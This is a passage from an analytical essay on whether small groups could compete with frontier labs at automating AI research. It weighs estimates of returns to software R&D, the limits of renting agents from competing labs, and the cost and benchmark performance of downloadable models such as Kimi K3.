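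Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024) put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought's 2025 report on the size and speed of a software intelligence explosion used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The historical figures may be too high for this purpose, because researchers' computing budgets grew over the same years. If σ is well below 1, r would fall further as labour grew while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

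Even a high r would do little for a small group working alone. A group with a thousandth of the lab's chips could run only a thousandth as many agents of the same quality. If the lab's first doubling took a year, the group's would take a thousand years. To keep up, the group would need the lab's discoveries or a much more efficient method of its own. An r above 1 would also make it harder to catch up later, because a lab that automated its research a few months early could gain a very large lead. If r were below 1, progress at the frontier would slow, and followers would have more time to copy it.

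### Renting an agent from a competitor

Anyone who uses a lab's best agent needs the lab's permission. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's own code by May, but that its terms of service forbid customers from using its tools to build competing services. A company trying to build AGI would struggle to argue that it wasn't competing. Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that such terms are standard among model providers and help keep frontier AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz, one of Mirendil's investors, thinks the labs are simply acting in their economic interest. He argues that an independent company therefore has to provide tools for AI research, which Mirendil hopes to do.

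A group whose only advantage is a secret method would also take a risk by renting an agent from a lab, because all the code and results the agent works on pass through the lab's computers. The group would have to rely on the privacy promises of a lab it is competing with.

The labs also have stronger models than the ones they sell. A lab can use a new model for its own research for months before any customer can, and it can choose not to release a model that is especially good at improving AI. So a small group that rents the best agent on the market is still using a weaker agent than its largest competitors.

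### What downloadable models change

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back, and a group can run the model on rented chips without showing anyone its work. One such model, Kimi K3, closed 52.2% of the gap in the speedrun, about as much as the second-best closed model. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which would fit on three machines with eight H100s each. Renting all three costs $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year. A group with $10 million can afford this, and the same machines could run many agents at once.

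Much smaller models can do some of the work. *Frontis-MA1* describes a downloadable model with 35 billion parameters, trained to write, debug, improve and combine machine learning programs. Its developers tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past machine learning competitions, with 12 hours and one RTX 4090 gaming card per task. Its average medal rate was 61%, compared with 39% for the model it was built from. A better search method raised this to 71%, above GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own coding tool and close to Kimi K3. These competitions have clear scores and reward known techniques, so they test routine engineering better than invention.

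Downloadable models thus weaken the labs' control over who can use agents, but whoever has the best models still has a lead. In the speedrun, Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in a day, whereas Kimi K3 was at 3,125 after a day and took 3.6 days to reach its best result. Being months behind matters little to a group that wants to reproduce AGI later, since it can wait for better models. A group that wants to be first can't wait, and it would be using Moonshot's model, which cost far more to develop than the group could have spent.
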